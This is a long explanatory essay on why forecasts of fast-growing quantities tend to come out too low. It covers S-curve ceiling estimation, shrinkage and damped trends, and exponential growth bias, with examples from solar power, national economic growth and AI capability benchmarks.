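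*AI 2027* was a scenario, not a median forecast. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. If progress continued at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected training computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly.

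## Why early data cannot fix the top of an S-curve

Every trend in computing power will end eventually. To allow for this, a forecaster can fit an S-curve instead of extending the trend, and growth curves of this kind remain popular in the studies that Tsai and colleagues reviewed. But the early part of an S-curve contains very little information about its ceiling, so forecasts can come out too moderate even when the forecaster isn't cautious.

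### One history, two ceilings

The logistic curve from the first section, with K now standing for the ceiling, is

x(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − m)))

where b is the initial growth rate and m the turning point, when x reaches half of K. Long before the turning point, the exponential term is much larger than 1, and the curve is very nearly

x(t) ≈ K · exp(−bm) · exp(bt)

The early part of an S-curve is nearly exponential. Early data can be used to estimate the growth rate b and the product K · exp(−bm), where K is the ceiling and m is the time of the turning point, but many combinations of K and m give the same product. Doubling the ceiling and moving the turning point one doubling time later leaves the early curve almost unchanged.

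Suppose 5 per cent of households now own a product that has been spreading for several years. One forecaster fits a curve with a ceiling of 20 per cent (b = 0.40, m = 2.75 years from now). Another fits a curve with a ceiling of 90 per cent (b = 0.35, m = 8.09 years from now).

| Year | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| −4 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| −2 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Now | 5.0% | 5.0% |
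| +2 | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| +5 | 14.2% | 22.8% |
| +10 | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Up to the present, the curves are less than 0.1 percentage points apart. A survey of 10,000 households that finds 5 per cent ownership has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so it is too imprecise to distinguish them. Exponential growth at 0.34 a year with no ceiling would fit about as well.

The lower ceiling does show in the logarithmic growth rate, which falls from 0.39 to 0.31 a year on the first curve and only from 0.35 to 0.33 on the second. But real growth rates vary by more than this for other reasons. In the data from *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector* (Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes, 2017), the logarithmic growth rate of global solar capacity was 0.54 in 2008, 0.38 in 2009 and 0.55 in 2010.

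Both forecasts are below the trend. Growth of 0.35 a year would put ownership above 160 per cent in ten years, which is impossible, so some ceiling is necessary. With a reference rate of zero, k over those ten years is about 0.7 for the curve with the high ceiling and about 0.4 for the curve with the low one. The data fit both curves, so the difference comes from the forecaster's choice of ceiling.

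Three exact readings would determine K, b and m, but only if growth slows in exact proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, as it does on a logistic curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a curve that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Even unlimited perfect readings from below that halfway point would give no information about the ceiling.

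Sandberg and colleagues simulated an infection spreading through two groups, one with 10 per cent of the population and the other with 90 per cent. Two versions of the simulation, with different immunity levels and incubation periods, produced the same curve for 18 days and then diverged widely. Any forecast based on the first 18 days should have been the same for both. Something similar could happen in practice if a product's first buyers differ from later ones.

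### Ceilings that the forecaster supplies

When the data do not determine the ceiling, forecasters often supply it openly from a target or scenario. *Transmission grid extensions* (2013), a study of a fully renewable European electricity supply, fitted logistic curves to each country's past wind and solar shares together with its targets. *Beyond 2050* (2025) fitted global capacity together with an IEA scenario for net-zero emissions, while noting that the agency had repeatedly underestimated solar. This is a reasonable way to draw a path to a goal, but the top of the curve is then an input. If the scenario is too modest, the curve will be too, even though it looks as if it came from the data.

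### The Bass model

When the forecaster leaves the ceiling open, the fitting method has to find one. The best-studied case is the Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 and which market researchers still use to forecast sales of new products. If M is the number of people who will eventually adopt the product and A the number who have done so already, then

new adopters per year = (p + q · A/M) · (M − A)

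The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which people adopt without influence from others. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly existing adopters influence the rest. In a market of one million with p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, about 10,000 people adopt in the first year. Once 100,000 have adopted, the rate is 45,000 people a year, 36,000 of them through imitation. If p is zero, the model is the logistic curve with b equal to q.

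Users of the model had often noticed that the estimated ceiling tended to lie close to the number of adopters in the last year of data, wherever the data stopped. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) examined this pattern in twelve innovations. It fitted the model by non-linear least squares, which picks the parameters that minimise the sum of squared errors, and repeated the fit as later years were added. On average, each 10 per cent rise in observed adoption went with a rise of about 5 per cent in the estimated ceiling. At that rate, the estimated ceiling would roughly double while adoption quadrupled.

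Real products might not follow the Bass model, so Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated data that did. The estimates drifted by about the same amount. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling could be 20 per cent too low and q 30 per cent too high. They blame data that contain too little information for the number of parameters to estimate. The bias was worse when the data were noisier, had fewer points or stopped further below the true ceiling. A more flexible model increased the drift in six innovations where they tried it.

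A forecaster who reported each year's fit would therefore fail the revision test, because anyone who knew the method could predict that the next ceiling would be higher. The forecaster would seem to be taking in news too slowly, even though software had produced every number. But *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, a later analysis of simulated data and 12 real adoption histories, found that the estimates drift downward when the adoption curve is skewed further to the right than the Bass model allows.

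A better estimator could remove the bias, but it could not make up for the missing information. Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, proved a lower limit on the error of any unbiased estimate of M. After A adoptions, the expected squared error, as a fraction of M², is at least of the order of

M² / A³

This is small only when A exceeds M to the power of two-thirds. In a market of one million, that is about 10,000 adopters, ignoring constant factors. That is only 1 per cent of the market, but when imitation drives adoption and growth starts from a single adopter, about two-thirds of the time to peak sales has passed by then.

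The proof of this limit assumes that the forecaster has the right model, observes the time of every adoption, and knows both q and the product p · M, the yearly number of people who adopt at the start without any influence from others. Real forecasters have yearly totals that recessions, price changes and new policies also affect, so they usually need to wait longer. Baek and colleagues also show that q and p · M are much easier to learn than M, so early data can give a good estimate of growth but a useless one of the ceiling. The limit applies only to unbiased estimates, and a forecaster with independent evidence about the market's size can do better.

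### Twice the current level

Sandberg and colleagues report two typical errors in fitting S-curves to data that stop before the turning point. The fit places the turning point close to the present, and it gives a ceiling of about twice the current level. Each error implies the other, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its turning point.

Twice the current level is also what a forecaster might guess with no data on growth. If the current level is y and nothing indicates the scale of the ceiling, a standard assumption is that the ceiling exceeds any higher level z with probability y/z. The median estimate of the ceiling is then 2y. For the product that 5 per cent of households own, that is 10 per cent, even if ownership has doubled every two years. Sandberg and colleagues advise treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that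 growth meets strong resistance from the start.

Sandberg and colleagues' main example is oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many later forecasts placed the peak only a few years ahead, while production kept rising. They also mention a July 2020 paper that predicted 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times that many. Sandberg and colleagues chose these examples because the forecasts failed, so they illustrate the error but do not show how common it is.

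Their simulation is more systematic but gives a milder result. They took five noisy readings from before the turning point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and estimated the ceiling 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. But they began by assuming that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The average of that range is 1, the true ceiling, so the assumption probably kept the estimates from being further off.

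### Curves fitted to wind and solar power

Hansen and colleagues fitted logistic curves to global wind and solar capacity up to 2015. They concluded that growth was already slowing and that combined capacity would level off at no more than about 1.8 terawatts around 2030. The table compares their 95 per cent confidence intervals with the capacity that IRENA's *Renewable energy highlights* (2026) gives for the end of 2025.

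| | Capacity in 2015 | Estimated turning point | Estimated ceiling | Capacity in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 229 GW | 2013–14 | 314–397 GW | 2,397 GW |
| Wind | 433 GW | 2013–15 | 640–832 GW | 1,291 GW |

Both estimated ceilings were less than twice the 2015 capacity, and both estimated turning points had only just passed, as Sandberg and colleagues would expect. By 2025, solar capacity was six times the top of the interval estimated for its ceiling. When Hansen and colleagues added the solar industry's forecasts up to 2020 to the data, the estimated ceiling roughly doubled, to 665–851 gigawatts, which solar has since passed as well.

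They had checked the method on nuclear and hydroelectric power by fitting curves to data from before 1985. The estimated ceilings were within 20 per cent of the eventual levels. But by their own estimates, hydropower in Europe had passed its turning point in the 1960s and nuclear power in 1982 or 1983. The check shows that the method can estimate the ceiling after growth has begun to slow, which is much easier than what they tried to do for solar.

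*Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector* (Rypdal, 2018) re-examined the question with wind and solar electricity data. Ordinary least squares gives most weight to the last few readings because they are the largest, so one weak year can pull the estimated ceiling down. Rypdal instead fitted the logarithms of the data, which gives early and late years equal weight. For solar, the squared error barely changed, from 0.1230 with a ceiling of 10,000 terawatt-hours a year to 0.1212 with a ceiling of a million, about 30 times the world's electricity generation in 2024. The best fit was an exponential, which has no ceiling.

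Rypdal's forecast for solar turned out to be too moderate, even though it came from a model without a ceiling. Rypdal did not expect exponential growth to continue, and preferred a curve on which growth slows steadily but never stops. On that curve, solar would overtake wind in about 2034. According to IRENA, solar generated 2,106 terawatt-hours in 2024 and wind generated 2,499. At that year's growth rates, solar would have caught up within about a year.

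National data show another way the method can fail. Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021) fitted growth curves to individual countries in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*. In a summary published by the Breakthrough Institute, *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, they report that among the 60 largest electricity markets, most countries with established growth were already past the turning point. At its fastest, wind typically gained 0.8 per cent of a country's electricity supply each year and solar 0.6 per cent.

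Several of the same researchers have since questioned whether these countries follow S-curves at all. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* that growth typically stops accelerating when wind or solar supplies only about 3 per cent of electricity. The share then rises fairly steadily for a long period, by around 0.7 percentage points a year, with occasional spurts. A logistic curve stops accelerating at half its ceiling, so it would put the ceiling near 6 per cent. Twenty more years of steady growth would bring the share to about 17 per cent. When Jakhmola and colleagues tested forecasts on past data, measures based on these phases predicted better than the parameters of fitted S-curves.

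### Scores that stop at 100 per cent

Test scores are an easier case, because the ceiling is not in doubt. With K fixed at 100 per cent, logistic progress is a straight line in log-odds, and only the slope and position of that line remain to be estimated. Gains that look very different in percentage points can be about the same size on this scale:

| Rise in score | Percentage points | Log-odds |
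|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 19% | 9 | 0.75 |
| 50% to 67% | 17 | 0.71 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 0.75 |

In each row, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones slightly more than doubles.

If a score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in a year, a forecaster who adds two percentage points a year expects 14 per cent after another five years, while one who continues the trend in log-odds expects 60 per cent. In the middle of the scale, the choice of method hardly matters. After a rise from 40 to 50 per cent, both give 60 per cent for the following year. Near the top, adding a fixed number of points overestimates growth instead of underestimating it. After a rise from 80 to 88 per cent, adding eight points a year gives an impossible 104 per cent two years later, while the log-odds trend gives 96 per cent.

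If progress is logistic, adding points to the latest score therefore makes forecasts for a new and difficult test too low. A forecaster can make this error without being cautious or doubting the trend, simply by reading the next value off an ordinary chart. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, similarly warns that levels, logarithms and growth rates imply different notions of speed and acceleration.

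The log-odds scale is most useful to a forecaster at low scores, but it also magnifies noise there. On a test of 300 questions, one more right answer adds 0.16 to the log-odds of a system that scores 2 per cent, but only 0.01 for one that scores 50 per cent. A trend that starts from a handful of right answers is therefore very uncertain. The real ceiling can also be below 100 per cent if some questions are faulty. Even if the ceiling is known, progress towards it may not be steady.

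### Errors in both directions

Not knowing the ceiling makes central forecasts too low only if the forecaster also assumes a low ceiling or uses a method that is biased downwards. Suppose that half of all products with the history in the first table stop at 20 per cent of households and half at 90 per cent. A forecaster who always assumes a ceiling of 20 per cent will be much too low half the time, and one who always assumes 90 per cent will be much too high equally often. A forecaster who averages the two curves will have no bias, though each forecast will be far off.

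Fitted curves can also overshoot. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) forecast the number of research papers in different technical fields. S-curves were mostly about as accurate as ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extends a series from its own recent values, but for a minority of emerging technologies their average percentage error was about a hundred times larger. A forecast that is too low cannot be wrong by more than 100 per cent, so unless the usual errors were tiny, errors this large must have come from overestimates.

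The downward bias seems common, however. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that standard methods underestimate the ceiling even when the data cover 30 per cent of the curve. He corrects for this by simulating many data sets with a known ceiling, measuring how far the method falls short on them, and adjusting the real estimate accordingly.

In simulations by Van den Bulte and Lilien, the estimated ceiling was 20 per cent too low, a small error beside the twelvefold gap in the IEA's 2010 solar projection. That projection held yearly additions nearly flat and did not come from fitting an S-curve. An unknown ceiling also cannot explain low forecasts of AI benchmark scores, although some may be low partly because forecasters added percentage points. An unknown ceiling best explains forecasts like those of Hansen and colleagues, which came from fitting a curve with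 a free ceiling and accepting the result.

The histories of other technologies can supply some of the missing information. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, collected data on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their growth curves had very similar shapes. They used these shapes as a starting assumption and tested the method on past data. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when made decades ahead for a technology at only 5 per cent of its eventual level. But all 120 technologies had grown to maturity. A forecaster does not know whether a new technology will do the same, or whether it is at 5 per cent of its ceiling or at 50. For solar power in 2050, the paper's 90 per cent interval runs from 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold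 range.

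## When a moderate forecast is the best forecast

When a forecaster cannot tell where growth will end or how long its present pace will last, the most accurate forecast is often below the trend. Measured growth rates contain noise, so the fastest ones are on average partly due to luck, and all growth eventually reaches a limit. How far below the trend the forecast should be depends on the technology, and for some technologies it should be only slightly below.

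### The weight on an observed trend

Suppose each technology has a true growth rate θ, and these rates vary across technologies around an average r with variance T. A forecaster observes g = θ + e, where the error e has variance S and is unrelated to θ. The shrunken estimate r + k(g − r) then misses the true rate by (1 − k)(θ − r) − ke, and its average squared error is

(1 − k)²T + k²S

The first term is the cost of ignoring real differences between technologies, and the second is the cost of mistaking noise for growth. Their sum is smallest when k equals

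w = T / (T + S)

For example, if true logarithmic rates average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and yearly shocks also have a standard deviation of 0.15 (about the figure for solar panel prices), then T is 0.0225 and S is 0.0225 divided by the number of years of data. The table shows the best estimate for a technology that has grown at a logarithmic rate of 0.40 a year, or 49 per cent.

| Years of data | w | Best estimate of the rate | Multiple after 10 years |
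|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 33 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 47 |
| Trend unchanged | 1 | 0.40 | 55 |

Technologies that have grown at 0.40 over five years of data have true rates averaging 0.35, and the other 0.05 is luck. Over twenty years, luck accounts for very little. Noise is therefore a reason for considerable caution about a new AI benchmark, but for almost none about a trend as old as Moore's law.

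True rates can also change. If a technology's true rates in the observed and forecast periods have a correlation of ρ, and the spread of rates stays the same, the best weight falls to ρT / (T + S). More past data will not raise the weight above ρ.

Limits matter little until a technology gets near them. Without a limit, something that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years. On a logistic curve, it grows 24-fold if it starts at 1 per cent of its ceiling, and 7.8-fold if it starts at 10 per cent. With a reference rate of zero, the right k is 0.92 in the first case and 0.59 in the second. As before, forecasters cannot tell from early data which case applies.

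### Growth rates of countries

Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared growth in income per head over successive decades in up to 142 countries. Regressing one decade's growth on the previous decade's gave coefficients between 0.21 and 0.38; the coefficient would be near 1 if fast growers stayed fast. Pritchett and Summers put the best weight on past growth at around 0.3, or at 0.2 or less for forecasts further ahead.

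China's income per head grew by 9.7 per cent a year in 2000–10. A regression that also allowed for the level of income severely shrank that rate, predicting growth of 5.0 per cent a year for the decade from 2013 and 3.3 per cent for the one after. That would make China's economy worth $21 trillion in 2033, compared with $60 trillion if the trend continued. According to World Bank figures, growth in 2013–23 was between 5 and 6 per cent a year, so the regression was much closer than the trend.

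Professional forecasters had shrunk their forecasts less than history warranted. Pritchett and Summers found a slope of 0.48 between the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 2014–18 and past growth, while the slope for actual growth over similar periods was 0.26. If that history was a fair guide, a slope test of the forecasts should give about 0.5, a sign of too little shrinkage. The forecast of 6.5 per cent for China, however, turned out about right.

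Extrapolation can look impressive when growth is already close to the average. Denmark's income per head grew by 1.9 per cent a year between 1890 and 1916. Extending that rate for the next 94 years predicts income in 2010 to within about 1 per cent. But the world average was also about 2 per cent, so a forecaster who used that average instead of the Danish trend would have made a similar prediction.

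### Choosing the comparison class

A weight of 0.3 would be far too low for many technologies. Countries' growth rates differ by only a couple of percentage points, whereas transistors have improved far faster than beer for decades, so T is much larger for technologies. Farmer and Lafond's back-tests showed no significant bias in forecasts about a decade ahead, which also suggests a higher weight but doesn't prove it.

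The forecast can depend heavily on the choice of reference class. Suppose a quantity has been doubling yearly, a logarithmic rate of 0.69, and the error variance is 0.02. A forecaster might compare it with industries in general, whose rates average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The weight on the observed rate is then 0.11, and the forecast is growth of 13 per cent a year. If the forecaster instead compares it with digital technologies, and their rates average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.30, the weight is 0.82 and the forecast is 96 per cent a year.

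The observed rate is also evidence about whether the quantity belongs in the class. In the first comparison, 0.69 is more than four standard deviations above the average, even after allowing for noise, so the quantity almost certainly belongs in a different class. The formula doesn't account for this, because it applies the same weight to every observation, however extreme. If a class contains a few members that really do grow very fast, an extreme rate should be shrunk less than the formula shrinks it.

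But forecasters can test some versions of the claim that a case is special. Many people expected China's size to make its growth more durable. Pritchett and Summers left China and India out of the data and found that growth persisted less in large economies. They did find that booms lasted longer than slumps, with average persistence coefficients of 0.44 for countries growing faster than average and 0.07 for those growing more slowly. Even the higher figure implied growth of only about 5 per cent a year for China.

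### Damped trends

Statisticians have tested moderate forecasts on thousands of real series. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, started from Holt's method, a standard way to extend a straight-line trend, and added a damping parameter φ. If L is the current level and b the current growth per period, the forecast for h periods ahead is

L + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) · b

With φ = 1 the trend continues unchanged, and with φ = 0 there is no growth. For values in between, each period adds less than the one before, and the forecast levels off at L + bφ/(1 − φ). If a quantity doubles every year and the method is applied to its logarithm, φ = 0.9 gives 13-fold growth in five years, compared with 32-fold if the trend continues. With a reference rate of zero, k is 0.74 over five years and 0.59 over ten, so damping shrinks distant forecasts more than near ones.

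*Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2011) describes a model in which the damping parameter, φ, is the fixed chance that a trend survives each period. *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) gives the average length of a run as φ/(1 − φ), which is nine periods when φ is 0.9 and one period when φ is 0.5. A damped forecast averages over futures in which the trend survives and futures in which it breaks, so it will usually look too low while the trend lasts.

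In 1985 Gardner and McKenzie tested their damped-trend method on 1,001 business, economic and demographic series. The average error was 16.2 per cent, against 18.1 per cent for undamped straight lines. The advantage grew from 0.4 percentage points one period ahead to 3.1 points at 18 periods. However, most of the yearly series in a smaller sample had strong trends. The fitting procedure damped only about a fifth of them, and accuracy hardly changed. A rival system that damped every trend produced forecasts well below the data when a trend was strong.

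The M3 competition of 2000 compared forecasting methods on 3,003 time series. Gardner and McKenzie refitted the damped trend to these series and found that the best fit included damping for 84 or 70 per cent of them, depending on how the starting values were chosen. Their breakdown by type of data is more relevant to technology. A fully persistent trend fitted 29 to 43 per cent of the yearly series but only 5 to 21 per cent of the monthly ones.

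The Theta method, which won M3, moderates the trend even more crudely. It is equivalent to fitting a straight line to the data and continuing at half its slope, which corresponds to k = 0.5 and a reference rate of zero. Gardner notes that it did much worse than the damped trend on a set of telecommunications data.

Halving worked again in the M4 competition of 2018, which had 100,000 series. In *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) built a simple method that halves the average past growth, which it measures in logarithms for about 97 per cent of the yearly series. Its average error on yearly data was 13.6 per cent, slightly better than the 13.9 per cent of the more elaborate method they had entered. But damping alone did not win. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that first place went to a hybrid of statistics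 and machine learning, whose error was 9.4 per cent below that of a benchmark combining simple methods.

The choice of error measure affects these results. An ordinary percentage error, as used in the 1985 test, favours low forecasts because they can never be more than 100 per cent out. M3 and M4 used a symmetric version, which divides the error by the average of forecast and outcome. Castle and colleagues show that this favours high forecasts. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 150 has an error of 40 per cent, while a forecast of 50 has an error of 67 per cent. Damping did well on both measures, so the choice of measure cannot explain its success.

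It is less clear whether the success carries over to fast-growing technologies. Castle and colleagues simulated series to imitate the yearly M4 data, with average growth of about 3 per cent a year and yearly shocks at least twice that size. Global solar capacity, by contrast, grew at logarithmic rates of 0.38 to 0.55 in 2008–10, roughly five times the variation between those years. In the simulations, halving the trend did worse as growth became stronger. Its error was about the same as that of a more flexible method when growth averaged 1 per cent, but 13 per cent larger when growth averaged 5 per cent.

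Some evidence also comes from forecasts of new products. Gardner cites a 1989 book by Schnaars that reviewed thirty years of published forecasts for new technologies and markets. Schnaars found that most of them were too high and advised readers to lower any trend estimate, especially one based on accelerating growth.

### Two possible trends

A forecaster may be unsure which of two trends applies. In early 2025, METR's time horizon had doubled every seven months over the long run and about every four months more recently. Over a year, the slower trend multiplies the horizon by 3.3 and the faster one by 8. If the two trends are equally likely, the middle forecast on a log scale is a factor of 5.1. Whichever trend continues, this forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.6.

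Forecasting the middle is still sensible. Choosing either trend gives a perfect forecast half the time and an error of 0.89 in logarithms the other half. The middle always gives an error of 0.45, which halves the average squared error, but every forecast between the trends has the same average absolute error. Errors grow with the horizon. After three years, the trends give 35-fold and 512-fold growth, and the middle is off by a factor of 3.8.

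Averaging doubling times instead of growth rates gives a lower growth forecast. The average of four and seven months is 5.5 months, which implies 4.5-fold growth in a year. A forecaster who reasons in doubling times will therefore shrink the estimate a little further without meaning to.

Todd cites this kind of doubt as a big reason for forecasting too little AI progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or give way to the older one, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two. Progress then followed the faster trend. Todd also gave too little weight to further acceleration, and did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark is as large as one from 10 to 20.

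The halfway explanation fits some of Todd's forecasts better than others. Todd predicted 32 per cent on FrontierMath and dates the forecast to the end of 2026, although the panel's question covered the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. If the forecast was really for 2025, it is close to the 34 per cent that comes from adding percentage points at the recent pace. If it was for 2026, it is lower than even that method would give. Either way, thinking in percentage points explains the forecast better than splitting the difference between two exponential trends.

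By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes. Todd's later forecast put the 80 per cent time horizon at six hours by the end of 2026. The record in April 2026 was 1.5 hours. Doubling every seven months from there would give about 3.5 hours by the end of the year, and doubling every four months would give 6.4, so Todd's forecast was about nine-tenths of the way from the slower trend to the faster one. This is one person's account of past errors, written after the outcomes were known. In the same account, Todd suspects that a forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

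The LEAP superforecasters' median of 3.5 hours followed the slow trend, although the evidence was almost evenly balanced between the slow and fast trends. The record had risen sixfold in about thirteen months, when the slow trend implied 3.6-fold growth and the fast one 9.5-fold. A middle forecast would have been 4.7 hours. But a forecaster who thought the slow trend slightly more likely, at odds of 60 to 40, would have had a median close to the slow trend's figure. When a forecaster splits probability between two trends, a small preference for one can move the median most of the way to that trend's figure.

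It is unclear whether forecasters should pull a recent trend toward the long-run one. Gardner objects to a rule that recommends this and knows of no evidence for it. Every lasting change in trend looks at first like a short-term departure from the old trend. In Gardner's example, a product's growth is ending, and returning to the long-run trend makes the forecast too high. The same rule makes the forecast too low when growth speeds up.

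### Median, mean and most likely value

Two forecasters with identical beliefs can publish very different numbers. Take the earlier technology with five years of data, whose estimated growth rate is 0.35. Its multiple after ten years is uncertain because the estimate may be wrong and because new shocks will arrive. In logarithms, these add variances of 0.375 and 0.225, a total of 0.60. If the logarithm follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then the multiple has

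median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2), most likely value = e^(μ − σ²)

Here μ is 3.5, which gives the following:

| Number reported | Multiple after 10 years | Implied k |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 18 | 0.63 |
| Median | 33 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 45 | 0.93 |
| Trend unchanged | 55 | 1 |

The most likely value is less than half the mean, although both describe the same beliefs. A few very high outcomes pull up the mean, while the peak of the distribution lies at the low end. A forecaster who reports the most likely value therefore looks even more timid than one who reports the median. Methods that work in logarithms can produce a median unintentionally. Castle and colleagues converted their forecasts back from logarithms without a correction, which gives a median if the errors are symmetric.

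The most likely date for an event sounds bold, whereas the most likely quantity sounds cautious. This is because a distribution over dates usually has a long tail of late dates, which puts the most likely date before the median. If the median is five years away and the logarithm of the waiting time has a standard deviation of 0.6, the most likely time is three and a half years away and the mean is six. Todd describes *AI 2027* as a modal forecast, meaning the course of events its writers thought most likely, and notes that this came earlier than their median.

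### What rational shrinkage looks like afterwards

A forecaster who shrinks by the right amount should pass the slope test, because k equals w and the slope, w/k, is then 1. In the five-year example, where w is 0.83, a forecaster who set k to 0.5 would get a slope of 1.67.

A slope reliably above 1 therefore shows that the forecaster gave the trend too little weight, but not why. The forecaster may have misjudged compound growth, feared looking foolish or chosen the wrong comparison class. Growth may also have become more persistent, in which case the weight was reasonable when the forecaster chose it.

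Revisions are harder to interpret. Suppose a forecaster begins with equal odds on doubling times of seven months and four months, and each measurement of the time horizon has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 in natural logarithms. If the fast trend is real, a typical reading after six months raises the probability of that trend to 75 per cent, which raises the forecast for the full year from 5.1-fold to 6.4-fold growth. If the slow trend is real, the forecast falls to 4.1-fold. Over many such cases, the upward and downward revisions cancel out, as the revision test requires.

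If the fast trend is real, a moderate forecast that has been revised upward will probably be revised upward again. Someone who examines only that episode will see what looks like slow learning, even if the forecaster is updating correctly. But uncertainty between the two trends justifies a moderate forecast only while the doubt is reasonable. By the end of the year, the probability of the fast trend is about 99 per cent on a typical reading. The IEA kept raising its solar projections for well over a decade, much longer than such uncertainty could justify.

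### Many misses from one acceleration

Twenty forecasts that were all too low can be weak evidence of bias if they depended on the same uncertain event. Suppose all twenty were halfway between the same two trends, and each trend was equally likely to continue. All twenty would be too low if the faster trend continued and too high if the slower one did, so there would be an even chance of twenty low forecasts without any bias. That chance would be about one in a million if the forecasts were independent and each was as likely to be too high as too low.

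Errors usually share only part of their cause. If n errors have the same variance and every pair has correlation c, their average is as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent errors. Twenty errors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/c.

Recent AI forecasts probably come close to this. In the same two years, better models raised scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, lengthened the time horizons METR measures, and increased companies' revenue. The LEAP panel's low forecasts on these measures and Todd's two clear misses largely come from one underestimate of how fast models would improve after 2024. Asking more people does not make the errors independent, because everyone was forecasting the same outcomes.

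Forecasts from different periods add more evidence. The 2021 and 2022 forecasts of language-model scores were too low for reasons that predate the later acceleration, so AI provides perhaps two or three separate surprises. That is weak evidence of a general bias, but each surprise should have led forecasters to give higher odds to another. Someone who had watched language models beat expectations in 2022 and 2023 had reason to consider the faster trend more likely than not in 2025. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey may have done so, since their benchmark forecasts were only slightly too low on average.

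## Anchoring, misjudged compound growth and damped trends

A forecaster who expects a trend to continue can still publish too low a number, because compound growth is hard to work out by intuition. If $100 grows by 10 per cent a year for 20 years, it becomes $673, but someone who leaves out the growth on earlier growth would say $300. Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate compound growth exponential growth bias. Anchoring and trend damping can have a similar effect. In anchoring, people start from a number at hand and move too little from it. In trend damping, they continue a trend at a flatter slope than the data show. All three lower forecasts of fast growth, so telling them apart also takes evidence about slow growth and falling quantities.

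### Two models of misjudged growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of air pollution that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years. They asked them to estimate by intuition what the index would be five years later, as Teichman and Zamir recount in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (2022). Wagenaar and Sagaria counted 25,000 as correct. In some versions of the task, nine in ten answers were less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds were less than a tenth of it. Drawing the series as a curve or asking for each of the five years in turn did not help.

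An answer one tenth of the correct value can still allow for substantial growth. For this series, it would be 2,500, which is 17 times the latest value. In terms of growth rates, k is a little over one half, and compounding turned that misjudgement into a tenfold error.

Wagenaar and Sagaria described the answers with a simple formula. When a quantity really grows by a factor of (1 + p)^t, people perceive

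a(1 + p)^(bt)

with b below 1. The constant a makes up for a little of the loss. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, report that b was typically below 0.2 and that a was 1 or slightly more. At b = 0.2, someone looking at the pollution index would expect it to reach only about 400 after five years. If a is exactly 1, the formula is the same as shrinkage with a reference rate of zero and k equal to b.

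The economists Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, proposed a different model, in which people compound part of the growth and add up the rest in a straight line. If a quantity grows by a fraction i in each of T periods, and c is the share of the growth that a person compounds, the perceived multiple is

(1 + ci)^T + (1 − c)iT

A person with c = 1 perceives compound growth correctly, and a person with c = 0 perceives it as a straight line. The table shows both models for a quantity that doubles every year. The value of 0.53 is the median c that Levy and Tasoff estimated for Americans.

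| Years | Actual multiple | Wagenaar and Sagaria, b = 0.2 | Levy and Tasoff, c = 0.53 | Straight line, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.15 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 10.7 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4 | 75 | 11 |

The models differ most clearly in the first row. Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula implies that people underestimate growth even over a single period, before any compounding. But Levy and Tasoff found that three-quarters of their sample got a single period exactly right. In their model, k is 1 after one year and falls to 0.68 after five and 0.62 after ten, so the bias distorts long forecasts most. It poorly explains a forecast that misses badly within a year, unless the forecaster thinks of the growth as monthly or quarterly.

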